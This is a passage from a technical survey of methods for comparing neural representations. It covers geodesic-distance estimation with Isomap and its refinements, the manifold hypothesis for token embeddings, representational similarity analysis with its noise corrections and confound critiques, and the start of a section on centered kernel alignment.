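Tenenbaum and colleagues prove that the route lengths converge to the true geodesic distances as the number of points grows. How quickly they converge depends partly on two properties of the manifold. The minimum radius of curvature, r₀, is the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic. The minimum branch separation, s₀, describes how closely separate stretches of the manifold approach each other. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) defines s₀ as the largest number such that any two points less than s₀ apart in a straight line are at most πr₀ apart along the manifold. Arc B has an r₀ of 0.764, and its s₀, the gap between its ends, happens to be the same.

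To keep every estimate from falling short by more than a fraction λ, the threshold must satisfy

ε < s₀ and ε ≤ (2/π) r₀ √(24λ).

The first condition rules out links between separate stretches. The second limits how much shorter each link can be than the curve it spans. The 24 in the second condition comes from the earlier approximation for chord length. With ε = 0.5 on arc B, this condition guarantees that no estimate is more than 4.4% too short.

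The proof also requires a minimum density of points, which can be high. For arc B with ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 6,500 randomly placed samples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no estimate is more than 5% too long. This is the worst case, and far fewer samples are usually enough. But halving the permitted excess multiplies the required density by at least 2^d on a d-dimensional manifold, which is about a thousand when d is 10. *Learning Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs, Part 1* (2026) still relies on this theorem, with the same two parameters.

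No distance threshold works for the five samples on arc B. Adjacent samples are 0.930 apart and the two ends are 0.764 apart, so any threshold that joins adjacent samples also joins the ends and closes the arc into a ring. Joining nearest neighbours fails too, because the nearest neighbour of input 0 is input 4, at the other end of the arc.

Adding a sample halfway between each pair of neighbours makes nine samples, with neighbours 0.491 apart. A threshold between 0.491 and 0.764 now joins all the neighbours and nothing else. The route from end to end consists of eight links and has a length of 3.93, against a true distance of 4. The table gives the estimates for the original five inputs:

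| Steps apart | True geodesic distance | Five samples, ε = 1 | Nine samples, ε = 0.7 | Nine samples, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.860 | 1.964 | 1.964 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.694 | 2.947 | 1.746 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.764 | 3.929 | 0.764 |

At least seven evenly spaced samples are needed for any threshold to work. Joining each sample to its two nearest neighbours requires at least twelve, because a sample at the end of the arc has only one immediate neighbour. Its second nearest neighbour can be the sample at the opposite end, as it is with nine samples.

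### Short circuits

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only one link, between the two ends of the arc. This false link is a short circuit that lets paths cross the gap instead of following the arc. It changes 10 of the 36 distances among the nine samples and reduces the longest of them, between the two ends, from 3.93 to 0.764.

Noise can create the same link at an unchanged threshold by moving the two ends closer together. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) made this their main criticism of Isomap in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*. They took the published Swiss roll and code, with a threshold of 5 that worked on the clean data, and added a small amount of random noise to each point. The resulting map had large folds and preserved neither the distances nor the layout of the sheet. They argued that a much smaller threshold would not necessarily help, because it can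 break the graph into disconnected pieces. Choosing the right threshold would require knowing the manifold's shape in advance, which is what Isomap is meant to find. They also objected that the basic idea was not new, since neuroscientists had already used geodesic distances to flatten maps of the brain's folded surface.

Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the threshold was too large for that much noise. At the same noise level, thresholds between 4.3 and 4.6 preserved the layout of the sheet. To find such a threshold without knowing the manifold, they proposed trying a range of values and checking how many points drop out of the main connected piece of the graph and how badly the estimated distances fit into a flat space of few dimensions. On the noisy roll, a threshold of 5 left 25% of the variance in the distances unexplained, while thresholds between 3.5 and 4.6 left at most 1%. With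 1,000 points, the method could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of up to about 12% of the separation between turns of the roll, and with 2,000 points, up to 20%.

The reply answers the claim that nobody can choose a threshold without prior knowledge, at least for the Swiss roll. But the check on fit assumes that a flat space can reproduce the correct distances. Distances around a ring don't fit exactly into a plane, so a poor fit there may not indicate a false link. Tenenbaum and colleagues also accept that, at high noise levels, lowering the threshold can't remove all the false links.

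By their rule, if noise moves no point by more than c, the largest safe threshold falls by 2c. In the nine-sample example, the largest safe threshold falls from 0.764 to 0.764 − 2c, while neighbours may be as much as 0.491 + 2c apart. A safe threshold is therefore certain to exist only if c is below 0.068, or 9% of the gap between the ends.

In *EntroPath*, Rola (2026) measured how noise affects shortest-route estimates of geodesic distance on a Swiss roll of 2,000 points. For each point, Rola ranked the other points by estimated distance and compared this with their ranking by true geodesic distance. The average rank correlation was 0.834 without noise and 0.650 under heavy noise. At twice that noise level, it was close to the 0.53 of plain Euclidean distance.

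Shortest routes have a much smaller advantage on manifolds that don't fold back on themselves. On a sphere, Rola found a correlation of 0.994 for shortest routes and 0.990 for Euclidean distance, because the chord between two points lengthens with the arc between them, up to half a circle. Even on the Swiss roll, the gap narrowed to 0.934 against 0.899 when most of the points came from one part of the spiral. Rola also warns against the common practice of judging these methods against shortest routes through clean data. This favours methods that resemble shortest routes, and it changed the ranking of several competitors on the evenly sampled roll.

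### Removing or outweighing false links

False links are not always longer than true ones, so deleting unusually long links is not a reliable way to remove them. Saidi and colleagues instead look at the points around each link. If a link follows the manifold, the neighbours of its two ends should largely overlap or be joined to each other. If it crosses a gap, it may be the only short route between the two groups of neighbours.

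They measure this with Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which is a property of a link in a graph rather than of the manifold. For a link between x and y, take the neighbours of each end, leaving out x and y. Match one group to the other as cheaply as possible, and let W be the average number of links between matched points. The curvature is

κ(x, y) = 1 − W.

The Ollivier-Ricci curvature of a link is 1 when its two ends have the same neighbours, and −2 when every matched pair of neighbours is three links apart, with the only short route running through the link. ORC-ManL sets aside the links with strongly negative curvature and checks whether the remaining links connect the ends of each one. It restores the link if they offer a fairly short route, and deletes it if the detour is longer than about 13ε at the reported settings.

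On five two-dimensional test surfaces, ORC-ManL removed 89% to 100% of the false links, on average, and none of the true ones. Using curvature without the second check removed nearly all the false links, but also 13% to 18% of the true ones. Removing the longest links, with a cut-off tuned by hand for each surface, eliminated 27% to 89% of the false links and up to 35% of the true ones. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) also finds length alone unreliable, and proposes another kind of curvature that removes fewer true links when used without the second check.

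ORC-ManL needs dense sampling. In the nine-sample example with the false link, every sample has exactly two neighbours, so every link, true or false, has a curvature of −2. The method would set all the links aside, find no other routes between the samples and delete the whole graph.

Fixed cut-offs can also miss false links that fall just on the wrong side of the threshold. *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) keeps the links in the graph but lengthens them more the lower their curvature is. Before a constant rescaling, a link with curvature 1 keeps its length, one with curvature 0 doubles in length, and the multiplier grows without limit as curvature approaches −2. Shortest routes therefore avoid suspect links. However, the method is designed to make clusters stand out, and its distances are no longer direct estimates of geodesic distance.

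Rola's method, EntroPath, reduces the influence of any single link by counting many routes instead of one. Each link has a weight that shrinks with its squared length, and a route's weight is the product of its links' weights. EntroPath adds the weights of all routes between two points with a set number of steps and, after a normalisation, takes the negative logarithm of the total. Two points are close if short routes or many comparable routes connect them. Under heavy noise, EntroPath had a correlation of 0.774 with the true distances, compared with 0.650 for shortest routes. But on the unevenly sampled roll, its correlation was 0.882, which was lower than for shortest routes and slightly lower than for Euclidean distance. Its values can also violate the triangle inequality, so they aren't distances in the strict sense.

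### Fitting a curve or surface

Another approach is to reconstruct the manifold and measure paths along the reconstruction. Arias-Castro and Chau compare the errors of the two approaches. Let h be the largest distance from any point on the manifold to its nearest sample. Ignoring constants, routes through a neighbour graph can be too long by a fraction of up to about h/ε, because they zigzag between samples, and too short by a fraction of up to about ε², because their links cut across curves. Allowing longer links (a larger ε) reduces the first error and increases the second. The best compromise sets ε in proportion to h^(1/3), which leaves an error proportional to h^(2/3).

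Arias-Castro and Chau prove that measuring distances on a mesh of small flat pieces through the samples can reduce the error to the order of h², and that no method can achieve a better rate. Halving h then cuts the error bound by 75%, compared with 37% for the graph. However, the mesh in their proof is impractical to compute, and the more practical one they discuss requires the direction of the surface at every sample. With any method, halving h takes roughly 2^d times as many samples on a d-dimensional manifold.

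The problem is much easier if the manifold is a curve and the experimenter knows the order of the inputs along it. The five inputs on arc B have known values from 0 to 4. Joining them in that order gives an end-to-end length of 3.72, with no risk of a false link because the links come from the labels rather than from distances. A circle fitted through the points has exactly the right radius and gives a length of 4. Tenenbaum and colleagues mention using the order in which observations were made in a similar way. Researchers have since fitted curves to language model activations using labels, but this assumes that the labelled variable varies smoothly along a single curve.

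### Measuring paths through a decoder

If a later part of a network turns activation vectors into outputs, the outputs can supply the measure of length. Let D be this decoder and let z be an activation vector. The decoder's Jacobian J(z) is the table of rates at which each output changes with each activation. With Euclidean distance between outputs, a small step v in activation space has an output length of

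√(vᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) v).

The matrix J(z)ᵀJ(z), where J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian at z, is the decoder's pullback metric. It determines how long a small step from z is in the decoder's output space. Adding these small lengths along a path gives the path's total length, and the geodesic between two points is the shortest path connecting them.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, used this idea to match the representations of different models. Searching for the shortest path between every pair of points would take too long, so they used a straight line between each pair's activation vectors. They ran several points along the line through the decoder and added up the distances between successive outputs. The total may overestimate the true geodesic distance but can't underestimate it. On 100 images from each of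 two datasets, these totals had rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00 with those from optimised paths.

Yu and colleagues then described each image by its distances to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. If two models arrange images in the same way, an image should have similar distances to the anchors in both. An earlier method used cosine similarity instead. For pairs of autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, the decoder-based distances matched images across models almost perfectly with few anchors, and consistently better than cosine similarity did.

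On larger vision models, the results depended on the decoder. The models, a ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, have no decoder that reconstructs images, so Yu and colleagues trained small decoders on top of them, one to classify the images and another to tell every training image apart. The first two rows of the table show how well each method found the same image in another model, where 1 means the correct image always ranked first. The last two rows show how accurately a classifier trained on one model's lists worked on another's.

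| Test | Cosine similarity | Classifying decoder | Image-distinguishing decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images, CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 |
| Matching images, ImageNet | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 |
| Transferring a classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.915 |
| Transferring a classifier, ImageNet | 0.549 | 0.501 | 0.479 |

On CIFAR-10, the classifying decoder was worst at matching individual images and best at transferring a classifier. This makes sense, because training a classifier does little to separate two pictures of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, cosine similarity was best at transferring a classifier, so decoder-based distance isn't better for every purpose.

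The same dependence appears on arc B. A decoder that returns the two activations unchanged puts the ends 0.764 apart. A decoder that computes the input's value from the angle, with its output rising from 0 to 4 across the gap, puts them 4 apart. But the straight-line approximation fails with this second decoder, because the line from input 0 to input 3 crosses the gap. The output rises from 0 to 4 and then falls back to 3, for a total of 5 instead of 3. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can get worse where the space is strongly curved, typically far from the training data, and suggest using neighbour graphs to keep paths near the data.

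### Data without a manifold

All of these methods return numbers whether or not the data lie on a manifold. Tenenbaum and colleagues applied Isomap to handwritten digits that they said had no clear manifold geometry, and still obtained meaningful coordinates. A sensible-looking result is therefore weak evidence that the data lie on a manifold.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this assumption for language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS, 2025). They studied token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each word or word fragment before any further processing. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a radius r. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, this count should grow roughly as r^d, so plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of r should give a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is evidence against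 the embeddings lying on such a manifold.

They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can resemble a sheet with some thickness. Close up, its points spread in every direction, but farther out they spread only along the sheet. The slope may therefore fall as the radius grows, but it should not rise.

Embeddings from all four models tested (GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) failed the manifold test at some tokens, and all but Pythia's also failed the fibre bundle test. The tokens responsible were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their results differed significantly, which suggests that training strongly influences where the irregularities occur.

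A failure means the space near a token either isn't smooth or bends more sharply than the test allows. The experiment covers only the embedding table, whereas most comparisons of representations use deeper layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a typical transformer carries the irregularities through to its output, but they did not test hidden layers.

A geodesic can exist even where the data are not smooth. Two cones that touch at their tips do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the shared tip looks flat, but the shortest path from one cone to the other passes through that tip. The proof that shortest paths through a neighbour graph converge to the right length assumes a smooth manifold, so convergence is no longer guaranteed in such cases.

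If the data form separate clusters, no path on the data connects them, and the distance between clusters depends on which links the researcher allows. If the data fill a solid region with no holes or indentations, paths can run straight through it, and the lengths of the shortest routes approach Euclidean distance as the samples become denser. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* examines more generally which distance the routes converge to for a given way of weighting the links. In *(Deep) Generative Geodesics*, Kim, Puthawala and colleagues (2024) define path length using the likelihood of the data under a generative model, so researchers don't have to decide exactly where a manifold begins and ends. None of these distances simply estimates length along a known surface, so each needs its own justification.

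### What geodesic distance leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of geodesic distance leaves out how the manifold is embedded in activation space. Any comparison based on geodesic distances therefore treats line A and arc B as the same, although a linear readout can recover the inputs' values exactly from line A but not from arc B. On arc B, the best-fitting linear readout (a weighted sum plus a constant) returns 1.17, 0.39, 2.00, 3.61 and 2.83 for inputs 0 to 4. It explains 65% of the variance in the values but reverses the order of inputs 0 and 1 and of inputs 3 and 4.

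## Comparing tables of distances: representational similarity analysis

A set of distances, whether Euclidean or geodesic, describes only one representation. To compare two, researchers often use representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, which have no units in common. For each system, the researcher fills a table, called a dissimilarity matrix, with the dissimilarities between pairs of inputs. A matrix for N inputs is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so it holds N(N − 1)/2 separate values. The researcher lists these values in the same order for both systems and calculates how well the two lists agree.

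### Scores for the line and the arc

Line A and arc B each have five inputs, so each matrix holds ten pairwise distances. Researchers often compare two such lists using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one list is an increasing linear function of the other. The correlation is 0.22 with Euclidean distances and 1 with true geodesic distances, because the two geodesic matrices are identical.

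| Distance used in both matrices | Comparison between matrices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Pearson correlation | 0.22 |
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson correlation | 0.06 |
| Euclidean, squared or not | Spearman rank correlation | 0.20 |
| Euclidean | Cosine | 0.89 |
| True geodesic | Any of these | 1 |

The cosine score of 0.89 is high mostly because distances are positive. A matrix of ten equal distances would also score 0.89 against line A. A cosine between matrices is therefore hard to interpret alone, though it can still help rank several models against the same data.

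Estimated geodesic distances don't reliably give a score of 1. With five samples on arc B, the shortest routes include the false link between its ends, so the correlation with line A is only 0.26. With nine samples and a threshold of 0.7, the correlation rises to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 restores the false link, and the correlation for the original five inputs falls to 0.23.

The score also depends on which inputs the experimenter includes. Without input 4, the four inputs on arc B cover only 225 degrees, and the Euclidean matrices correlate at 0.86. An experimenter who left out one end of the range would conclude that a line and an arc are much the same.

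### What noise does to the distances

Noise in brain recordings makes distances look longer. Even if two inputs evoke the same true response, their measured responses differ, so the measured distance is greater than zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, show that the expected measured squared Euclidean distance is the true squared distance plus the noise variance of the difference between the two responses.

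This matters more when noise lengthens some squared distances more than others. Suppose an experimenter records arc B from a noisy system and averages the repetitions of each input. For inputs 0 to 3, the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each unit. Input 4 has a quarter as many usable trials, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. The squared distance between inputs 0 and 1 rises from 0.865 to an expected 0.865 + 2(0.09 + 0.09), or 1.225. The squared distance between inputs 0 and 4, the two ends of the arc, rises from 0.584 to an expected 0.584 + 2(0.09 + 0.36), or 1.484. The ends now seem farther apart than neighbouring inputs 0 and 1, so these distances no longer show the fold.

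Cross-validation removes this bias. The experimenter divides the recordings into M independent parts, such as separate scanning runs, and calculates the difference δ between the responses to the two inputs in each part. Squaring the average difference is the same as averaging all the products δₘ·δₙ, including those in which a part meets itself and its noise is squared. The cross-validated estimate leaves those products out:

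d² = (1 / (M(M − 1))) × the sum of δₘ·δₙ over all m ≠ n.

Noise in separate parts of the data is independent, so the products of the noise terms average to zero. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it can be negative when the true distance is small, which is why *Statistical inference on representational geometries* uses the term "dissimilarities" rather than "distances". Whitening the responses by the noise covariance before applying the formula gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance.

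This estimate has greater variance than the ordinary one because it uses fewer products. If the true distance is zero and the noise is Gaussian, its variance is twice as large with two parts and 11% larger with ten. Diedrichsen and colleagues find that the extra variance matters less when the true distance is large.

They also simulated how badly the bias can mislead. Their data were pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the noise in successive conditions, as can happen when a scanner records conditions in a fixed order. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was right, but ordinary distances favoured the first in about 77% of simulations. Cross-validated distances favoured each model half the time.

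Noise correlations can also come from the analysis. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure*, found that linear regression, the usual way of estimating responses from functional MRI (fMRI) scans, adds spurious structure to similarity matrices. Cross-validation helps only if the parts of the data it compares have independent noise.

Many fMRI studies use correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors across units. This is the same as subtracting each vector's mean and then taking one minus the cosine. If two inputs evoke no real response, their activation vectors are unrelated noise, so the correlation is near 0 and the distance is near 1, even though no decoder could tell the inputs apart. The measure also needs many units. With two units, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so correlation distance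 can't describe line A or arc B.

Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish each pair of inputs and use its accuracy as the dissimilarity. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared the reliability of accuracy with that of correlation, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and accuracy did poorly. Guggenmos et al. (2018) found that weighting each classification by the classifier's confidence improves reliability in magnetoencephalography (recordings of the brain's magnetic fields). Among distance measures, they recommend cross-validated Euclidean distance as the default.

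### Choosing how to compare the matrices

The right way to compare the tables depends partly on how the researcher estimated the distances. Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every value, so it is unaffected by noise bias in squared distances if the bias is the same for every pair. Rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so it suits models that predict which pairs are closer but not by how much. Neither correlation corrects for some inputs being noisier than others, as with input 4, because uneven noise changes the order of the distances.

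Cosine similarity between distance matrices assumes that a distance of zero is meaningful. This makes sense for cross-validated distances, where zero means that two inputs evoke the same response. Noise biases ordinary distances, which shifts their zero point and distorts the score.

All these comparisons treat the entries of a matrix as separate pieces of evidence, but they aren't. The distances from input 0 to inputs 1, 2 and 3 all depend on the measured response to input 0, so an error in that response changes all three. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive the covariance matrix V of these errors and use it to whiten the lists of distances. If d and m are the lists for the data and the model, the whitened cosine is

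dᵀV⁻¹m / √((dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)).

In simulations with Gaussian noise, this score, computed from cross-validated distances, identified the correct model almost as often as the best possible statistical test. With ordinary distances, it is equivalent to linear CKA. The score whitens the errors in the distances, whereas whitening the activation vectors changes the distances themselves.

These corrections give better estimates of straight-line distance, but they don't help if the question is about distance along arc B.

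### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, modify the matrices so that they depend more on which inputs are neighbours and less on exact distances. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies how a shape is connected, including how many holes it has, regardless of stretching and bending. Their method, topological RSA, replaces each distance d with

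- 0 if d is at most l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

The thresholds l and u are percentiles of the distances in each matrix, so the method also works for systems that respond on different scales. Setting l to 0 and u to the maximum keeps all the distinctions in the original matrix. Moving the thresholds close together leaves little more than a record of which pairs are neighbours.

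Lin and Kriegeskorte argue for compressing large distances because a decoder gains little from further separation once two inputs are far apart. The earlier formula for decoding errors supports this. Increasing the separation from 1 to 3 standard deviations of the noise cuts the error rate from 31% to 7%, but going from 6 to 8 cuts it only from 0.13% to 0.003%. They add that in a space with many dimensions, a linear readout can usually separate randomly placed clusters into any two groups, whatever the exact distances between them. They therefore expect large distances to vary between individuals without affecting what the system computes.

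Large distances still matter for some readouts. On line A, input 4 is farther from input 0 than input 3 is. A low u would erase this difference, which is part of what lets a weighted sum recover the values.

They argue that differences between small distances are unreliable because of measurement noise, and that a decoder can't distinguish such close inputs anyway. The point about decoders is weaker because, under the same formula, the error rate falls fastest when the separation is near zero, from 50% to 40% over the first half standard deviation. The case for the lower threshold therefore rests mainly on measurement noise.

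Thresholding removes most of the disagreement between arc B and line A. If l and u are set so that neighbouring inputs count as touching and inputs two or three steps apart count as fully separate, the only remaining difference is the distance between the two ends, which count as touching on the arc but not on the line. The correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.82. It doesn't reach 1 because the method starts from Euclidean distances, and the Euclidean distance between the arc's ends is small.

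Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose a matrix of shortest paths. They find the paths as Isomap does, but use u as the threshold and the transformed distances as link lengths, so links originally shorter than l have length zero. If this lower threshold, l, is high enough to reduce the links between neighbours on line A to zero, every path along the line also has length zero and all five inputs seem to coincide.

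### Four versions of a figure of eight

Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate the three kinds of matrix with 40 inputs placed around a figure of eight. In the flat version, the curve lies almost in a plane and crosses itself in the middle, making two holes. A bent version keeps the crossing but changes many straight-line distances. They also make an untangled version of each shape, in which a tiny displacement separates the two strands at the crossing and leaves a single loop.

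Matrices of Euclidean distances grouped the shapes by whether they were flat or bent. The displacement at the crossing barely changed any straight-line distance, so untangling a shape had little effect on these matrices. Thresholded matrices, with l at 0 and u at 0.075, reflected both bending and crossing. Shortest-path matrices mostly grouped the shapes by whether they crossed, because a crossing shortens the paths between many pairs of inputs.

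This sensitivity is useful for finding out whether a representation crosses itself. But a false link caused by noise can have the same effect on the matrix as a real crossing, and it may be impossible to tell from a finite sample which is present. Lin and Kriegeskorte also point out that the path length between two inputs depends on which other inputs the experiment includes, while the Mahalanobis distance between them does not.

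### Tests on brain regions and network layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte used cases with a known answer to test whether topological matrices are better in practice. Their approach resembles a model-recovery test, in which researchers generate data from a known model and check whether their procedure identifies it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls model recovery the gold standard and notes that most such tests of neural networks as brain models have used noiseless activations. In that paper's own comparisons of models with behaviour, the procedure identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets of data.

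The brain data came from an existing fMRI experiment in which 24 people saw 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. Each matrix held 1,891 distances, one for each pair of pictures. Lin and Kriegeskorte used eight regions of the visual system, from primary visual cortex to the anterior temporal lobe. They set aside one person at a time, averaged each region's matrix over the other 23 people, and labelled each of that person's regions according to the closest average. A good matrix differs between regions but is similar across people.

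The comparison covered ten random settings of l and u in each of five groups. Settings that kept most of the distances (geometry-sensitive) and settings close to a single threshold (topology-sensitive) identified regions about equally well (p = 0.434 for the difference). Settings with both thresholds low, which register only very close neighbours, did worse than either (p = 0.005 in both cases). The most accurate setting was l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, but many others came close. Roughly the smallest and largest thirds of the distances could be compressed without losing accuracy.

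The network test used ten copies of one image classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. Layers in one copy were identified from the average matrices of the other nine, using the same 62 pictures, while Gaussian noise of increasing strength was added to the distances. Geometry-sensitive settings were more accurate than topology-sensitive ones at noise levels of 0.2 and above, but the two did not differ significantly below 0.2. The purely local settings again did poorly in some comparisons. For shortest-path matrices, accuracy dropped steeply as l rose, because more paths collapsed to zero length.

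These results support compression without loss, but not a general advantage for topology or geodesic distance. In the network results, the full distances did better when noise was high, contrary to the hope that a coarser description would cope better with noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte say that their findings don't justify replacing geometric measures in RSA generally. Lin's (2023) thesis, *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, likewise reports that topological RSA identifies regions and layers as accurately as ordinary RSA, but not more accurately. The thesis does give one case where the transform helps with a curved pattern. A test of statistical dependence that used transformed distances detected a spiral relationship that a standard test on the original distances missed.

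The experiments also weren't designed to favour topology. Pictures of faces, objects and places have no simple expected shape, whereas the orientations of a bar should form a ring. Many dissimilarity matrices are compatible with a ring, so a researcher who predicts only that shape can't express the prediction as a single matrix. Topological RSA can test it directly, but it would miss uneven spacing around the ring, such as more space for vertical and horizontal bars than for oblique ones. That spacing reflects how precisely the system encodes each orientation.

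### High scores from confounded stimuli

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) argue that two systems can have similar dissimilarity matrices while responding to entirely different features of the stimuli. If glossy objects in a set of pictures also tend to be round, a system that encodes gloss and a system that encodes shape may place the same pictures close together, and so get a high similarity score because of which pictures were chosen.

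Their simplest demonstration uses two artificial systems. In one, the similarity of two inputs depends on the Euclidean distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. They gave both systems 100 points in two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These clusters differ in both position and direction from the origin, and the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. When the clusters were instead centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction, the correlation was low.

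They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network was trained on normal photographs, and others on photographs in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified perfectly when it was present and performed close to chance without it, so they had learned little else.

A search program chose the pixel positions. In one condition, the distances between positions correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the normal network. In that condition, when the test pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the maximum that two normally trained networks could reach. The scores were much lower when the distances between positions were unrelated or negatively related to the normal network's distances. Without the pixel,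 all the scores were low.

A similar experiment used recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures. Networks that relied on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels matched the macaque data as well as a normally trained network did. The supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.384 for the difference. When the matrices were built from individual pictures instead of category averages, the networks that relied on the patch scored higher than the normal one.

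To answer the objection that nobody would copy pixel positions from the target's own distances, Dujmović and colleagues used a set of pictures that researchers had already used to compare humans, monkeys and networks. Its categories form a hierarchy in which human and animal faces and bodies are animate, and natural and artificial objects are inanimate. They placed the pixels by hand according to this hierarchy, without consulting brain data. Networks trained on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normal networks did (p = 0.647), while networks trained on randomly placed pixels did worse. Real confounds could follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs more than ships in colour and texture as well as in shape.

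But the comparisons with brains have a weakness. The networks saw pictures containing the patches or pixels, while the monkeys and humans had seen the originals. An ordinary RSA study shows both systems the same pictures, and the patch-reading networks scored poorly on unaltered ones. The experiments show that a network using one crude feature can reproduce the arrangement found in a brain, but not that this happens in published comparisons. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though in a later version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they urge researchers to re-examine past conclusions.

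Another reply is that the arrangement is the representation, so two systems with the same arrangement represent the stimuli identically by definition. The supplement traces this dispute to the 1990s. The philosopher Paul Churchland held that people's concepts could be compared by their relative positions in each person's space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that if one person placed "dog" by size and speed and another by usefulness and furriness, the two positions could coincide without meaning the same thing. Dujmović and colleagues add that anyone who accepts Churchland's view must still explain why the similarity between two systems changes with the choice of pictures.

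RSA can be defended more modestly, without inferring which features a system represents. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) holds that RSA between systems mainly compares how their representations are structured, rather than establishing that either one represents a given feature. The confound experiments do not undermine this use. Dujmović and colleagues say they are criticising the conclusions people draw from RSA, not the method. They recommend testing on more varied sets of stimuli and changing one feature at a time. Using geodesic instead of Euclidean distance would not remove the confound, because it lies in the stimuli.

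### Low scores between similar networks

RSA can also make networks that compute the same feature look dissimilar. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two features of varying difficulty and compared them using RSA with Euclidean distance. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Easy features accounted for more of the variation in activity, and so for more of the Euclidean distance, even though the hard features mattered just as much to the networks' outputs.

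Duplicated units, which Theiss and colleagues also studied, have a similar effect. Adding three more copies of unit 2 to arc B quadruples that unit's contribution to every squared distance, and the correlation between the matrices for the original and altered arcs is only 0.70. *Contravariance Theory* finds that such redundancy, together with activity irrelevant to the task, can make the matrices of functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. Removing the irrelevant activity before calculating distances makes RSA scores agree again with how well a linear regression predicts one network's activity from the other's.

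*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines the same problem in deep linear networks, where it can be solved exactly. The networks' weights drift at random while their function stays fixed. If nothing else constrains the weights, the RSA score between two networks varies unpredictably, whether or not they compute the same function. Keeping either the weights or the activations as small as possible again leaves a single similarity matrix and a constant score. But the two constraints lead to different matrices, so a network with minimal weights and one with minimal activations can compute the same function and still get less than a perfect score.

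## Kernel similarity and CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations in the same two steps as RSA, but it starts from a table of similarities instead of a table of distances. The similarities come from a kernel, a function that equals the inner product of two activation vectors, possibly after some transformation φ:

k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y)

Without a transformation, this is the linear kernel, x·y. Applying a kernel to every pair of n inputs fills an n-by-n kernel matrix K.

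A table of similarities Kᵢⱼ can come from a kernel only if it is positive semidefinite, meaning that the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j is never negative, whatever the weights c₁ to cₙ. A kernel's table meets this condition because the sum equals the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ).

The next step is centring, which subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean from K and adds back the overall mean. In matrix form this is HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of ones. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean of the transformed vectors from each one. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, wanted a score that would identify good kernels for a learning algorithm, and found that centring was essential. In their simplest example, one class of points sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the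 kernel is x·y + 1. The kernel separates the classes perfectly, but without centring its alignment with the class labels is only 0.71 when the classes are equally common. With centring it is 1, however common each class is. Across different kernels on the Splice dataset, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the centred score and −0.45 with the uncentred score.

### The formula and the example

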